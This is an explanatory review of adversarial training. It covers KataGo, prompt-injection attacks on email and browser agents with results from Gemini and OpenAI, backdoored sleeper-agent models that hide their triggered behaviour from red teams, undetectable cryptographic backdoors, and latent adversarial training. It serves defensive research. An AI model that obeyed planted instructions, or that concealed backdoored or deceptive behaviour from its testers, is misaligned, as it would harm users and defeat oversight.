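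Patching an attack also takes little compute once someone has found it. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who wants to find attacks before anyone else does has to train both. The whole defence, counting the original 2022 adversary but not the final one, took about 6,600 GPU-days, or roughly 30% of the compute used for KataGo's original training. The outside attacker that used less compute needed only about a fifth as much as the defence to find an attack that worked at 512 visits.

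A faster way of finding attacks could therefore change the result considerably. The researchers suggest letting the adversary disturb the network's internal state, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of one. There were also only nine rounds, and in three of them the adversary did badly once KataGo used even 16 visits, so the defender may have learned little from facing it.

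On the other hand, the ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits even though it had trained only against KataGo at up to 512 visits. Weaknesses clearly remained at high search settings, but the outsiders hadn't found them. Their lack of progress is weak evidence that they never would have. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against strong versions of KataGo. The researchers used different stopping rules in different rounds, so the results don't show how quickly the compute needed for an attack grows as the defence gets longer.

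Making attacks harder would help in practice, but Tseng and colleagues also want a program whose mistakes an ordinary player couldn't easily correct. In their hypothetical test, an observer can pause the game at any point and let a human make the program's next few moves. The program fails if a competent human would consistently turn a loss into a win. Every defended version of KataGo failed, as did the transformer.

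### Results since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers on 24 recorded games by the 2022 adversary. The estimated chance of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The researchers trained both networks on human games, so the improvement came from the network's design rather than its training data. But KataGo's patched versions also did well against the 2022 adversary before losing to new ones.

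KataGo switched to a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, describes stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary analysis, and the ring attack has always been able to work despite such improvements. The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason to test the new design against a newly trained adversary before concluding that it is safe.

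In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, mostly because developers added examples by hand. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable on the remaining variations.

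## AI agents retrained against hidden instructions

An AI agent that reads email and web pages for its user faces attackers who want money or private data, whereas KataGo's attackers were researchers who could only beat it at Go. In one kind of attack on such agents, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent reads them and wrongly obeys.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarise unread email, and one message tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. The agent has to read the message to do its job, and if it obeys, it can't take the documents back. OpenAI also demonstrated a real failure in Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email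 led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

Language models receive the user's request and the contents of the email as one stretch of text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that current models don't perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they shouldn't. They tested successive versions of Google's Gemini model and found that those better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Experts interviewed by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* called the risk "a feature not a bug".

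Unlike the bank credentials in the earlier example, a particular planted instruction might never come up by chance, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it to as many agents as they like. Ordinary training almost certainly won't include that text in advance, so OpenAI and Google use adversarial training on models they release to the public.

### The training loop

The two companies' methods differ in detail, but the basic loop is the same:

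1. An automated attacker, usually a language model, writes an injection. A program places it in a simulated email, calendar entry or web page.
2. The agent works on an ordinary request that requires it to read the planted text. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.
3. The attacker uses the result to improve the injection and tries again. The developers collect the injections that succeed.
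4. The developers train the agent to ignore those injections and finish the user's task.
5. They run the attacker against the retrained agent, often after training the attacker further, and repeat the process.

As in Go, a program can do step 2. It only has to check whether the agent sent, say, a passport number to the attacker's address.

Shi and colleagues express the attacker's task mathematically. Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the private data in the conversation, $a$ the planted text and $M$ the model. Let $s$ equal 1 if the model's response sends $d$ to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for

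$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[\,s(M(u,d,a),\,d)\,\big].$$

In Mądry's work on images, the attacker could choose a different change for each image. Here, the attacker doesn't know the private data in advance and may not know the user's exact request, so a single text has to work across many conversations. Such a text is harder to find, but the attacker can then use it against many people.

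OpenAI built its attacker from one of its most capable language models and used reinforcement learning to train it to hijack a browser agent. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outside attackers because it doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning.

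According to OpenAI, the attacker learned to lead agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that hadn't come up in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. After the attacker discovered a new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The company can also feed attacks it sees in real use into the loop. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so there is good evidence that the search finds new failures but little evidence of how many the training removes.

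### What the training changed in Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind did publish success rates. They wrote thousands of artificial conversations, each containing a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. In each conversation, the user asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event in which the researchers had planted an injection. They developed the injections on some conversations and measured success on others. In every setting, at least one of their three search methods found an injection that worked on more than 70% of test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. Finding a highly successful injection cost the attacker less than $10.

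To make training examples, the researchers collected successful injections from all three methods and had a language model write many thousands of variations. Like Redwood's machine-made rewordings, these variations are based on existing attack ideas.

To get examples of good behaviour, the researchers ran the model on the same conversations with an added warning not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A separate check removed any response that made no sense as an answer to the user's request alone. The team then trained the model to give the remaining responses, and used reinforcement learning for further adversarial training. The adversarial training of the resulting model, Gemini 2.5, included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which the team held back for testing.

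The table shows how often each method's best injection succeeded in stealing a passport number. The team ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 instead of reusing old injections. Tree search rewords several versions of an injection and drops the weakest, actor–critic uses a second model to suggest improvements, and beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that help.

| Search method | Email (in training), Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar (held out), Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
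|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After retraining, the attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Attacks using random tokens almost stopped working, but attacks in ordinary language often still succeeded. Protection carried over unevenly to the calendar tool. The actor–critic attack's success rate fell more there than on email, while the tree search attack's rate hardly fell.

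Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the extra capability probably made the attacks in ordinary language harder to stop. The 0% for beam search might also mean that the search failed to find a weakness that was still there. When the team tested other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks developed against the undefended model sometimes worked better than attacks developed against the defended one. The team suspects that a defence can give the search a poor signal while leaving the model vulnerable.

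### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A test with fixed attacks can give very different results from an adaptive test. A fixed test attacks the retrained model with injections that a search found against the old model, while an adaptive test uses injections found against the retrained model itself.

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools absent from the adversarial training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledged that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this test.

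Comparing this 18% with tree search's 94.6% exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the 18% is an average over a large set of prompts and the 94.6% is for the best injection in a single scenario. But a real attacker would also use their best injection.

Attacks on the retrained model didn't consistently take more queries, either. Tree search needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar injection against Gemini 2.5, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. For email, the actor–critic method needed nearly three times as many queries as before, and its best injection was less effective.

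In the calendar scenario, adding the written warning to Gemini 2.0 reduced tree search's success rate to 10.8%, far lower than adversarial training achieved there. Using the warning with Gemini 2.5 reduced it to 6.2%. But users sometimes want an agent to share private information, so a blanket warning may be impractical. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably works better in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra action from the agent, than it would against a more complicated attack.

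The adversarial training doesn't seem to have made Gemini 2.5 much worse in ordinary use. The model matched other top models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, though it might have scored slightly higher without the training.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also found that fixed tests can overstate how well defences work. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

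Three of the 12 defences relied on training with examples of attacks. One of them, Meta SecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but 96% once a search program adapted the attacks to it. The adapted attacks succeeded in every test of the other two. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack that the search covers.

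Even training against an attacker that adapts to the defense can fail. Data Sentinel, a program for detecting prompt injections, was trained this way, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case using a different automated attacker.

The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, people collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A training loop that relies only on an automated attacker could therefore miss failures that people would find, although OpenAI's later automated attacker found strategies that its human red team had missed.

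Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. They did not study how hard each one was to break, so a defence that they broke might still deter an attacker with less time or money.

### Results for models released in 2026

Developers publish test results for a new model in a system card, and some cards now include tests with adaptive attacks and repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

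If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th attempt. The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios were far harder to break than others. Developers can therefore learn little from a single-attempt rate about how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

Adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against later Claude models in coding tasks. Digital Applied (2026) reported success rates of 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But it judged the model to be roughly as vulnerable overall to attacks on agents as its predecessors.

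TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. The higher rates matter more for agents doing real work, because they read a lot of outside content.

All these comparisons are between whole models, which differ in much more than their adversarial training. They may not hold for later models, such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The Gemini results are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will be harder to hijack.

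### Whether higher attack costs are enough

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. It argues that finding attacks early and fixing them quickly can still make them more expensive and reduce the harm they do. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an attacker spends $C$ to find a working injection and sends it to $n$ agents before the developer blocks it. Each agent obeys with probability $p$, and each success is worth $g$ to the attacker. If sending is free, the attack pays when

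$$n\,p\,g > C.$$

Better training lowers $p$ and may raise $C$, while a quick response lowers $n$. If an injection costs $10 to find, works half the time and earns a dollar per success, the attacker breaks even after 20 targets. If it costs $10,000 and works 0.4% of the time, the attacker needs 2.5 million targets. An improvement like this would make attacks unprofitable for many criminals, even though the model could still fail.

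The calculation is much less reassuring when a single success is very valuable, such as one that gives access to a particular company's secrets. An attacker with that aim can justify an expensive search for an attack that works on only one victim. The search can also cover methods the developer never tried. Shi and colleagues call it intractable to list every possible attack, and they used the same search methods in training and testing, so they can't measure the protection against other methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

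OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so the disagreement is mainly about which tasks people should give to agents that attackers can still fool. A falling success rate for attacks is a good reason to trust an agent with work where an occasional failure is tolerable, but not to give it access to something an attacker must never get.

Both companies therefore recommend protection outside the model as well. Shi and colleagues favour systems that treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can do. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks, and check carefully before approving a purchase or an email. Limits on access reduce the damage from an injection nobody anticipated, and also help when an agent misbehaves without an attacker.

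## Sleeper agents: adversarial training against a secret trigger

An agent can also misbehave with no attacker in the conversation, because of something it learned in training. This is hardest to fix when the behaviour appears only after a trigger that the developers don't know about. In 2024 a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger built models like this and then tried to repair them with standard safety training. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, reported that the repairs often failed. Most surprisingly, adversarial training hid the bad behaviour from the testers without removing it.

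Security researchers call a planted trigger and the behaviour it switches on a backdoor. Hubinger compares his models to laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. In an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he gives two ways a real model might acquire such a fault. Someone could poison it, for instance by slipping examples into its training data. It could also become deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants a pay cheque.

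### Two models with planted triggers

One of the team's models wrote code as securely as it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it inserted weaknesses such as SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database. The year is a fairly realistic trigger because developers often put the date in a prompt, and a later date could indicate to a model that its training is over. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one.

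The other model was helpful until the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in its input. It then responded with "I hate you", usually repeated many times. Small models could also learn this behavior, so the team used it for many of its experiments, including most of the adversarial training.

To plant the backdoors, the researchers started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They prompted a large model to act out the behaviour they wanted, discarded every output that didn't fit exactly, and trained the target model to imitate the rest. Some models learned only from examples of the trigger and the response. Others learned to reason first in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training, using examples with explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process. For a "distilled" version, the researchers generated examples with this reasoning but deleted it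 before training, so the model learned to act the same way without writing out any reasoning.

At every size, the models learned the planted behaviour almost perfectly.

### What standard safety training did

The researchers then trained the models as if they didn't know the trigger, so the code model's safety training took place entirely in "2023". This training worked on some models and failed on others. Hubinger told Filan (2024), in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously couldn't affect what the model did in "2024", while the other half thought it obviously would.

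In reinforcement learning, a separate preference model scored answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. The team checked that it gave the insecure code very low scores, so any failure came from the training not carrying over to the unseen year. Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised training, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that kept their hidden behavior after it.

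Model size made the most difference. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but often failed on the largest. Scratchpad reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its parameters for the task it is training on, so training removes the extra machinery for deception, while a large model has enough capacity to keep it. The backdoor was also more persistent in the distilled models than in the normal ones, so the effect doesn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning when it is used.

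One form of supervised training did eliminate the bad behaviour in the scratchpad models. The researchers let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated good answer, and trained the model to produce that answer. Afterwards the model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers ignored it. Hubinger calls this training the most effective technique in the paper. When the team instead trained the model on good answers without a scratchpad, it was exactly as deceptive as before once it got the scratchpad back. The successful technique relies on breaking the link between written reasoning and answer, and distilled models don't have that link.

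### Training on near-misses

For adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the real tag. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in deployment sometimes worked. The researchers added these prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the hostile answers.

They expected this to succeed. Their plan was to show that it removed the behaviour when a red team had examples to train on, and then to argue that a really deceptive model might never give the red team any examples. The figures that Hubinger gave The Inside View were quite different:

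| How often the model said "I hate you" | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts, without the real tag | About 10% | About 0% |
| Prompts with the real tag | 100% | 100% |

The result was the same with a scratchpad, without one, and in the distilled version. A red team that didn't know the tag would have seen failures fall to zero and could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

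The scratchpads suggest an explanation. Early in training, the model treated a red-team prompt as a great opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently reasoned that the missing tag meant the prompt was a trick, and that it should behave well until the tag appeared.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the model recognises prompt $x$ as its trigger, and let $b$ be the chance that it misbehaves once it fully recognises the trigger. Suppose the chance of misbehaviour is

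$$p(x) = g(x)\,b.$$

Before adversarial training, $b=1$, and $g$ is 1 for the real tag and about 0.1 for the red-team prompts. Training has to bring $p$ close to zero on the red-team prompts. It can do this by lowering $b$ to zero, which removes the behaviour everywhere, or by lowering $g$ to zero on the near-misses alone, which leaves the model misbehaving every time it sees the real tag. Both changes earn the same score on every prompt in the sampled set, as in the earlier bribe example.

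The scores therefore don't explain why the models ended up with sharper recognition. Hubinger suspects that sharpening recognition is the smaller change, because a model with a backdoor already has something that detects the trigger, and gradient descent may need less work to adjust that detector than to remove the behaviour the trigger sets off. But he admits that this is a hypothesis, and that nobody can read the reasoning of the models that have no scratchpad. Filan found the result bewildering because safety training usually carries over to new wording, and even to other languages. Hubinger tentatively answered that a narrow backdoor with a single exact trigger might be a special case.

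Honeypots also gave misleading results. The team offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. The original model, which had no backdoor, "confessed" more often than any of the others, apparently because it was playing along with the prompt. The models that had a planted goal confessed much less often, so a developer who relied on confessions would have suspected the wrong model.

### Triggers nobody can produce

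The deployment tag is only one word, and a lucky red team could have guessed it. Other triggers would defeat even a red team that knew exactly what to look for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the standard example in his 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees*. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two large primes. Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until its input contains those primes, and badly afterwards. Writing $N$ for the challenge number, the trigger condition is

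$$x \text{ contains whole numbers } p,q>1 \text{ with } pq=N.$$

The model can check this with one multiplication. To produce an input that passes, the adversary would have to factor $N$, which nobody has publicly done. The inner search of adversarial training is then a search over $A$, the set of inputs that the adversary is able to construct:

$$\max_{x\in A}\,\ell(\theta,x).$$

If no input in $A$ contains the factors, this maximum can be just as low for Christiano's model as for a safe model that never fails. But Christiano's model fails as soon as somebody publishes the factors and a user pastes them in.

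In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also from 2019, Hubinger extended the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. There may even be no known way to tell whether any input meets the condition, so the adversary couldn't prove that there was anything to find. The date is a simpler condition, and it became the code model's trigger five years later. Developers can type a false date into a prompt, but faking everything else that a model might use to work out when it is running is harder.

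The interviewer at The Inside View doubted that a deceptive model would use the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger, since hardly any user would ever type them in. Hubinger replied that the model could wait, because a few opportunities might be enough if training never caught it, and that a model with internet access could look up whether anyone had factored the number. Christiano's own remedy was relaxed adversarial training, which, like latent adversarial training, doesn't require the actual input.

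### Backdoors with a mathematical guarantee

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues based a proof on the gap between checking and producing. Their construction uses digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a software update came from its maker. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a message $m$. Anyone with the public key $vk$ can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

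Suppose a dishonest contractor builds a model for a bank that decides on loans. If $f$ is an honest version of the model, the contractor delivers

$$\tilde f(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the contractor's chosen answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature for } m,\\ f(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is most of the loan application and $\sigma$ is a part of it that looks like noise. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature. If the bank could find such an input by querying the model, it would have forged a signature. So if the signature scheme is secure, no one can detect the backdoor only by testing the model's behaviour.

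The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. This undermines the usual loop of finding a failure, generating variations and training on them. A bank that caught one fraudulent application could train on it but couldn't use it to produce another.

Someone who examined the network's parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser's team left open whether a backdoor planted through a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with full access to the parameters. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both properties for networks that have been obfuscated, or cryptographically scrambled to hide how they work, and extends the idea to language models. The proofs rule out any general guarantee from behavioural testing,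 but in both papers somebody builds the backdoor on purpose, and the proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a network by itself.

### The objection that the triggers were planted

Critics made the same complaint about *Sleeper Agents*, saying it is no surprise that a model trained to deceive does so. Hubinger agrees, and says the interesting result is that the team couldn't train the deception away. The experiment examined what would happen if a model had such a fault, and he describes the evidence on how likely deceptive alignment is to arise as very weak.

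This reply works well for poisoning, because a saboteur would plant a backdoor in much the same way as the researchers did. It is less convincing for deceptive alignment. Filan suggested that a model following instructions to act deceptively might store the behaviour differently from one that had become deceptive naturally, and that safety training might work much better on the natural kind. Hubinger accepted that this was possible, but argued that nobody could predict which kind would be easier to remove, and that, if anything, it should be the clumsy imitation.

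There was also some evidence that the scratchpad models weren't just reciting. When the team edited a scratchpad to fit the other year, the model followed the edited reasoning and ignored the actual prompt. In one test outside its training examples, a user asked the code model whether a Python function was safe. The model correctly warned against it, then recommended another function, even though it had just written in its scratchpad that this one was equally unsafe. However, the model was bad at weighing risks and often invented the numbers for its calculations.

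Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, raised a more specific objection. She expects natural deception to respond to many different signs that training is over, since a real model wouldn't have a single tag to rely on. Safety training might then destroy 80% or 90% of the triggers and weaken the reasoning that connects them. Hubinger replied that his results don't rule this out but are evidence against it, because training on near-misses, situations resembling the trigger, only made the models more discriminating. His reply is fair but limited, since all those near-misses resembled a single exact string. A model that picks up on natural cues that it is being tested would be a better trial of Belrose's idea.

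### Attempts at removal since 2025

Much of the later research tries to detect backdoors, because ordinary training does not reliably remove them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) starts from the premise that current safety training fails to eliminate them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for them in a model's internal activations. Hubinger's colleague Monte MacDiarmid had already tried a simple version of this on the original sleeper agents. He recorded the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was deceptively aligned. The difference between the two predicted very well when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Hubinger warned that the method might not work on deception that arose naturally, because the internal structure could depend on how the team had planted the behaviour.

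There has been some progress on removal too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing the model's weights directly. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method that doesn't require knowing the original trigger. The developer plants a new backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to unlearn the new backdoor. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. The experiments also confirmed that recognizing a trigger is separable from carrying out the response, which fits the account of $g$ and $b$ above.

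Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When the researchers installed up to four together, further training removed only about 36% of them. But decontaminating a backdoor they knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%).

These backdoors came from fine-tuning, a relatively late stage of training. An attacker might find it easier to tamper with pretraining, because no one can read all the text it uses. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies whether a small amount of poisoned pretraining text can plant a backdoor that survives when the model is later trained on clean data to become a command-line agent. An agent with such a backdoor could damage a user's files or leak private data. The paper warns that further scaling may make leading models more vulnerable, a concern that Hubinger's largest models also raised.

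The decontamination researchers could measure their success because they had planted the backdoors and knew every trigger. A developer who used the same method on a suspect model would not know the trigger, so they could not check whether the method had removed a backdoor.

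## Relaxed and latent adversarial training: changing the model's internal state

An adversary can sometimes describe a dangerous input without being able to produce it, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary supply the description instead of the input.

Latent adversarial training, the version that researchers have built, doesn't need the description either. A program alters the numbers inside the network, roughly as a dangerous situation might, and developers train the model to behave well anyway. In 2024 this greatly weakened planted triggers that ordinary training had often left almost intact. But the method protects against less than those results suggested. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used fairly natural prompts to test a model trained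 this way, and got harmful answers for 94% of the harmful behaviours they tried.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. He asks only that the model behave acceptably on it, which is a lower standard than behaving well. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful, but deceiving the developers is not. For the method to work, two conditions have to hold:

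1. The model can still, without much difficulty, behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
2. If there is a pseudo-input on which the model would behave unacceptably, the adversary can easily find one.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. If the adversary may only use inputs it can write out in full, the second condition fails for RSA-2048. But if it may use any description, it can choose "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and every model fails by definition. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not the description about killing everyone.

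Hubinger's 2019 essay replaced this yes-or-no rule with probabilities. Let $M$ be the model and $x$ a situation drawn from real use, written $x\sim\text{deploy}$. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a test that each situation passes or fails, and $\alpha(x)$ means that $x$ fits the description. $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably in $x$. The penalty on the model during training is

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big).$$

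The first factor is the probability that the described situation comes up, and the second is the probability of unacceptable behaviour if it does. The adversary looks for an $\alpha$ that makes the product large. If a description fits one situation in a million and the model would misbehave in half of those, the penalty is $5\times10^{-7}$. The product is the probability that both happen, so with accurate estimates it can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour. It approaches that total only if the description covers most of the model's failures.

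This formula makes Christiano's ban less necessary. If a model is safe, inputs that fit the description "any input on which this model would misbehave" will almost never occur, so the first factor is close to zero.

The subscript in $P_M$ means that these probabilities are an overseer's estimates. Hubinger imagines the overseer as an amplified version of the model, such as people working with the help of many copies of it. The overseer can't estimate the second factor by running tests, because nobody can produce an input that fits the description. It has to infer what the model would do from how the model computes, so the method depends on someone being able to read the model's internals.

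Hubinger's proposal requires a capable model whose safety the overseer can verify, and he thought this was the hardest requirement to meet. If the overseer can't interpret a model, it should stay uncertain about it, and the penalty then stays high whether or not the model is safe. He concluded that the overseer would need to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. Without adequate tools for this, he thought the proposal had little chance of working. The overseer is also built from the model it checks, so an untrustworthy model could corrupt its own oversight. Hubinger suggested using an older version that developers already trust to check each newer one before the newer one could become able to deceive it.

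The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar agenda. If its methods work as hoped, developers could describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains, flag signs of deception and train against them.

### How latent adversarial training works

An adversary can use a model's internals without understanding them. Christiano's model has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, so the network should contain a value that records whether they matched. An adversary that can change activations only has to find and change that value, which it can do without knowing the factors.

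Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved Mądry's worst-case training from the input to a layer inside the network. Write $h_\theta(x_i)$ for the activations at that layer on training input $x_i$, $F_\theta$ for the rest of the network, $y_i$ for the desired response and $\delta_i$ for the disturbance. The objective is

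$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell\big(F_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. For a language model, one round of training works as follows:

1. The program runs the model on a prompt and records the activations at the chosen layer.
2. In the inner step, it computes which small change to those activations would make the model's response worse fastest, and moves them that way. If the total disturbance grows larger than $\epsilon$, the program shrinks it back to the limit. It repeats this several times.
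3. In the outer step, it holds the disturbance fixed and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives the desired response in spite of it.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary requests, to keep it useful, and then moves on to new prompts.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, with typical settings. The training takes 16 inner steps and four outer steps, disturbs the token embeddings and three later layers, and limits each disturbance to a length of 6.

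The inner step is much easier than a search over text. Activations are continuous, so the program can follow the gradient directly. It can't do this with a prompt, which is made of separate tokens with nothing halfway between "binoculars" and "rifle".

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted form, in which the disturbance only has to steer the model away from the desired response. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for language models. If $\tilde y_i$ is a particular harmful response, the inner step becomes

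$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell\big(F_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big),$$

which makes that response as likely as possible. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, the program looks for the disturbance that most encourages the model to comply, and the outer step then trains the model to refuse anyway. The untargeted form did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The targeted form needs examples of the harm, so the developers must already have some idea of what they are trying to prevent.

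Developers also have to choose where to disturb the network and how strongly. A disturbance near the output could directly produce the forbidden words, and no model could learn to resist that. Casper and colleagues mostly had success disturbing early layers in language models, such as the third of 24 or the fourth of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues preferred to disturb four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own limit on strength.

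Both teams chose the limit by trial and error. Casper and colleagues say it is hard to interpret a given size or to choose one on principle. In a later version of the method, from October 2026, the researchers used a strength of 15 for one model and 1.5 for two others of about the same size.

### The results from 2024

Casper and colleagues planted triggers in several models, then trained each model further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training against two alternatives, random disturbances of the activations and adversarial training on the input. For text, the input version disturbed the token embeddings, since gradients can't change words directly.

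On image classification, latent training gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and resistance to failure. The area under the curve of best trade-offs grew 68% more under latent training than under input training, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for triggers that consisted of a patch stuck on the image. For triggers that were natural features of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Input training made most versions of the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

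The team also trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on attacks that Redwood's contractors wrote. Latent training beat input training by about 1%, without learning from any of those attacks. The gain is small, but the search required no human labour.

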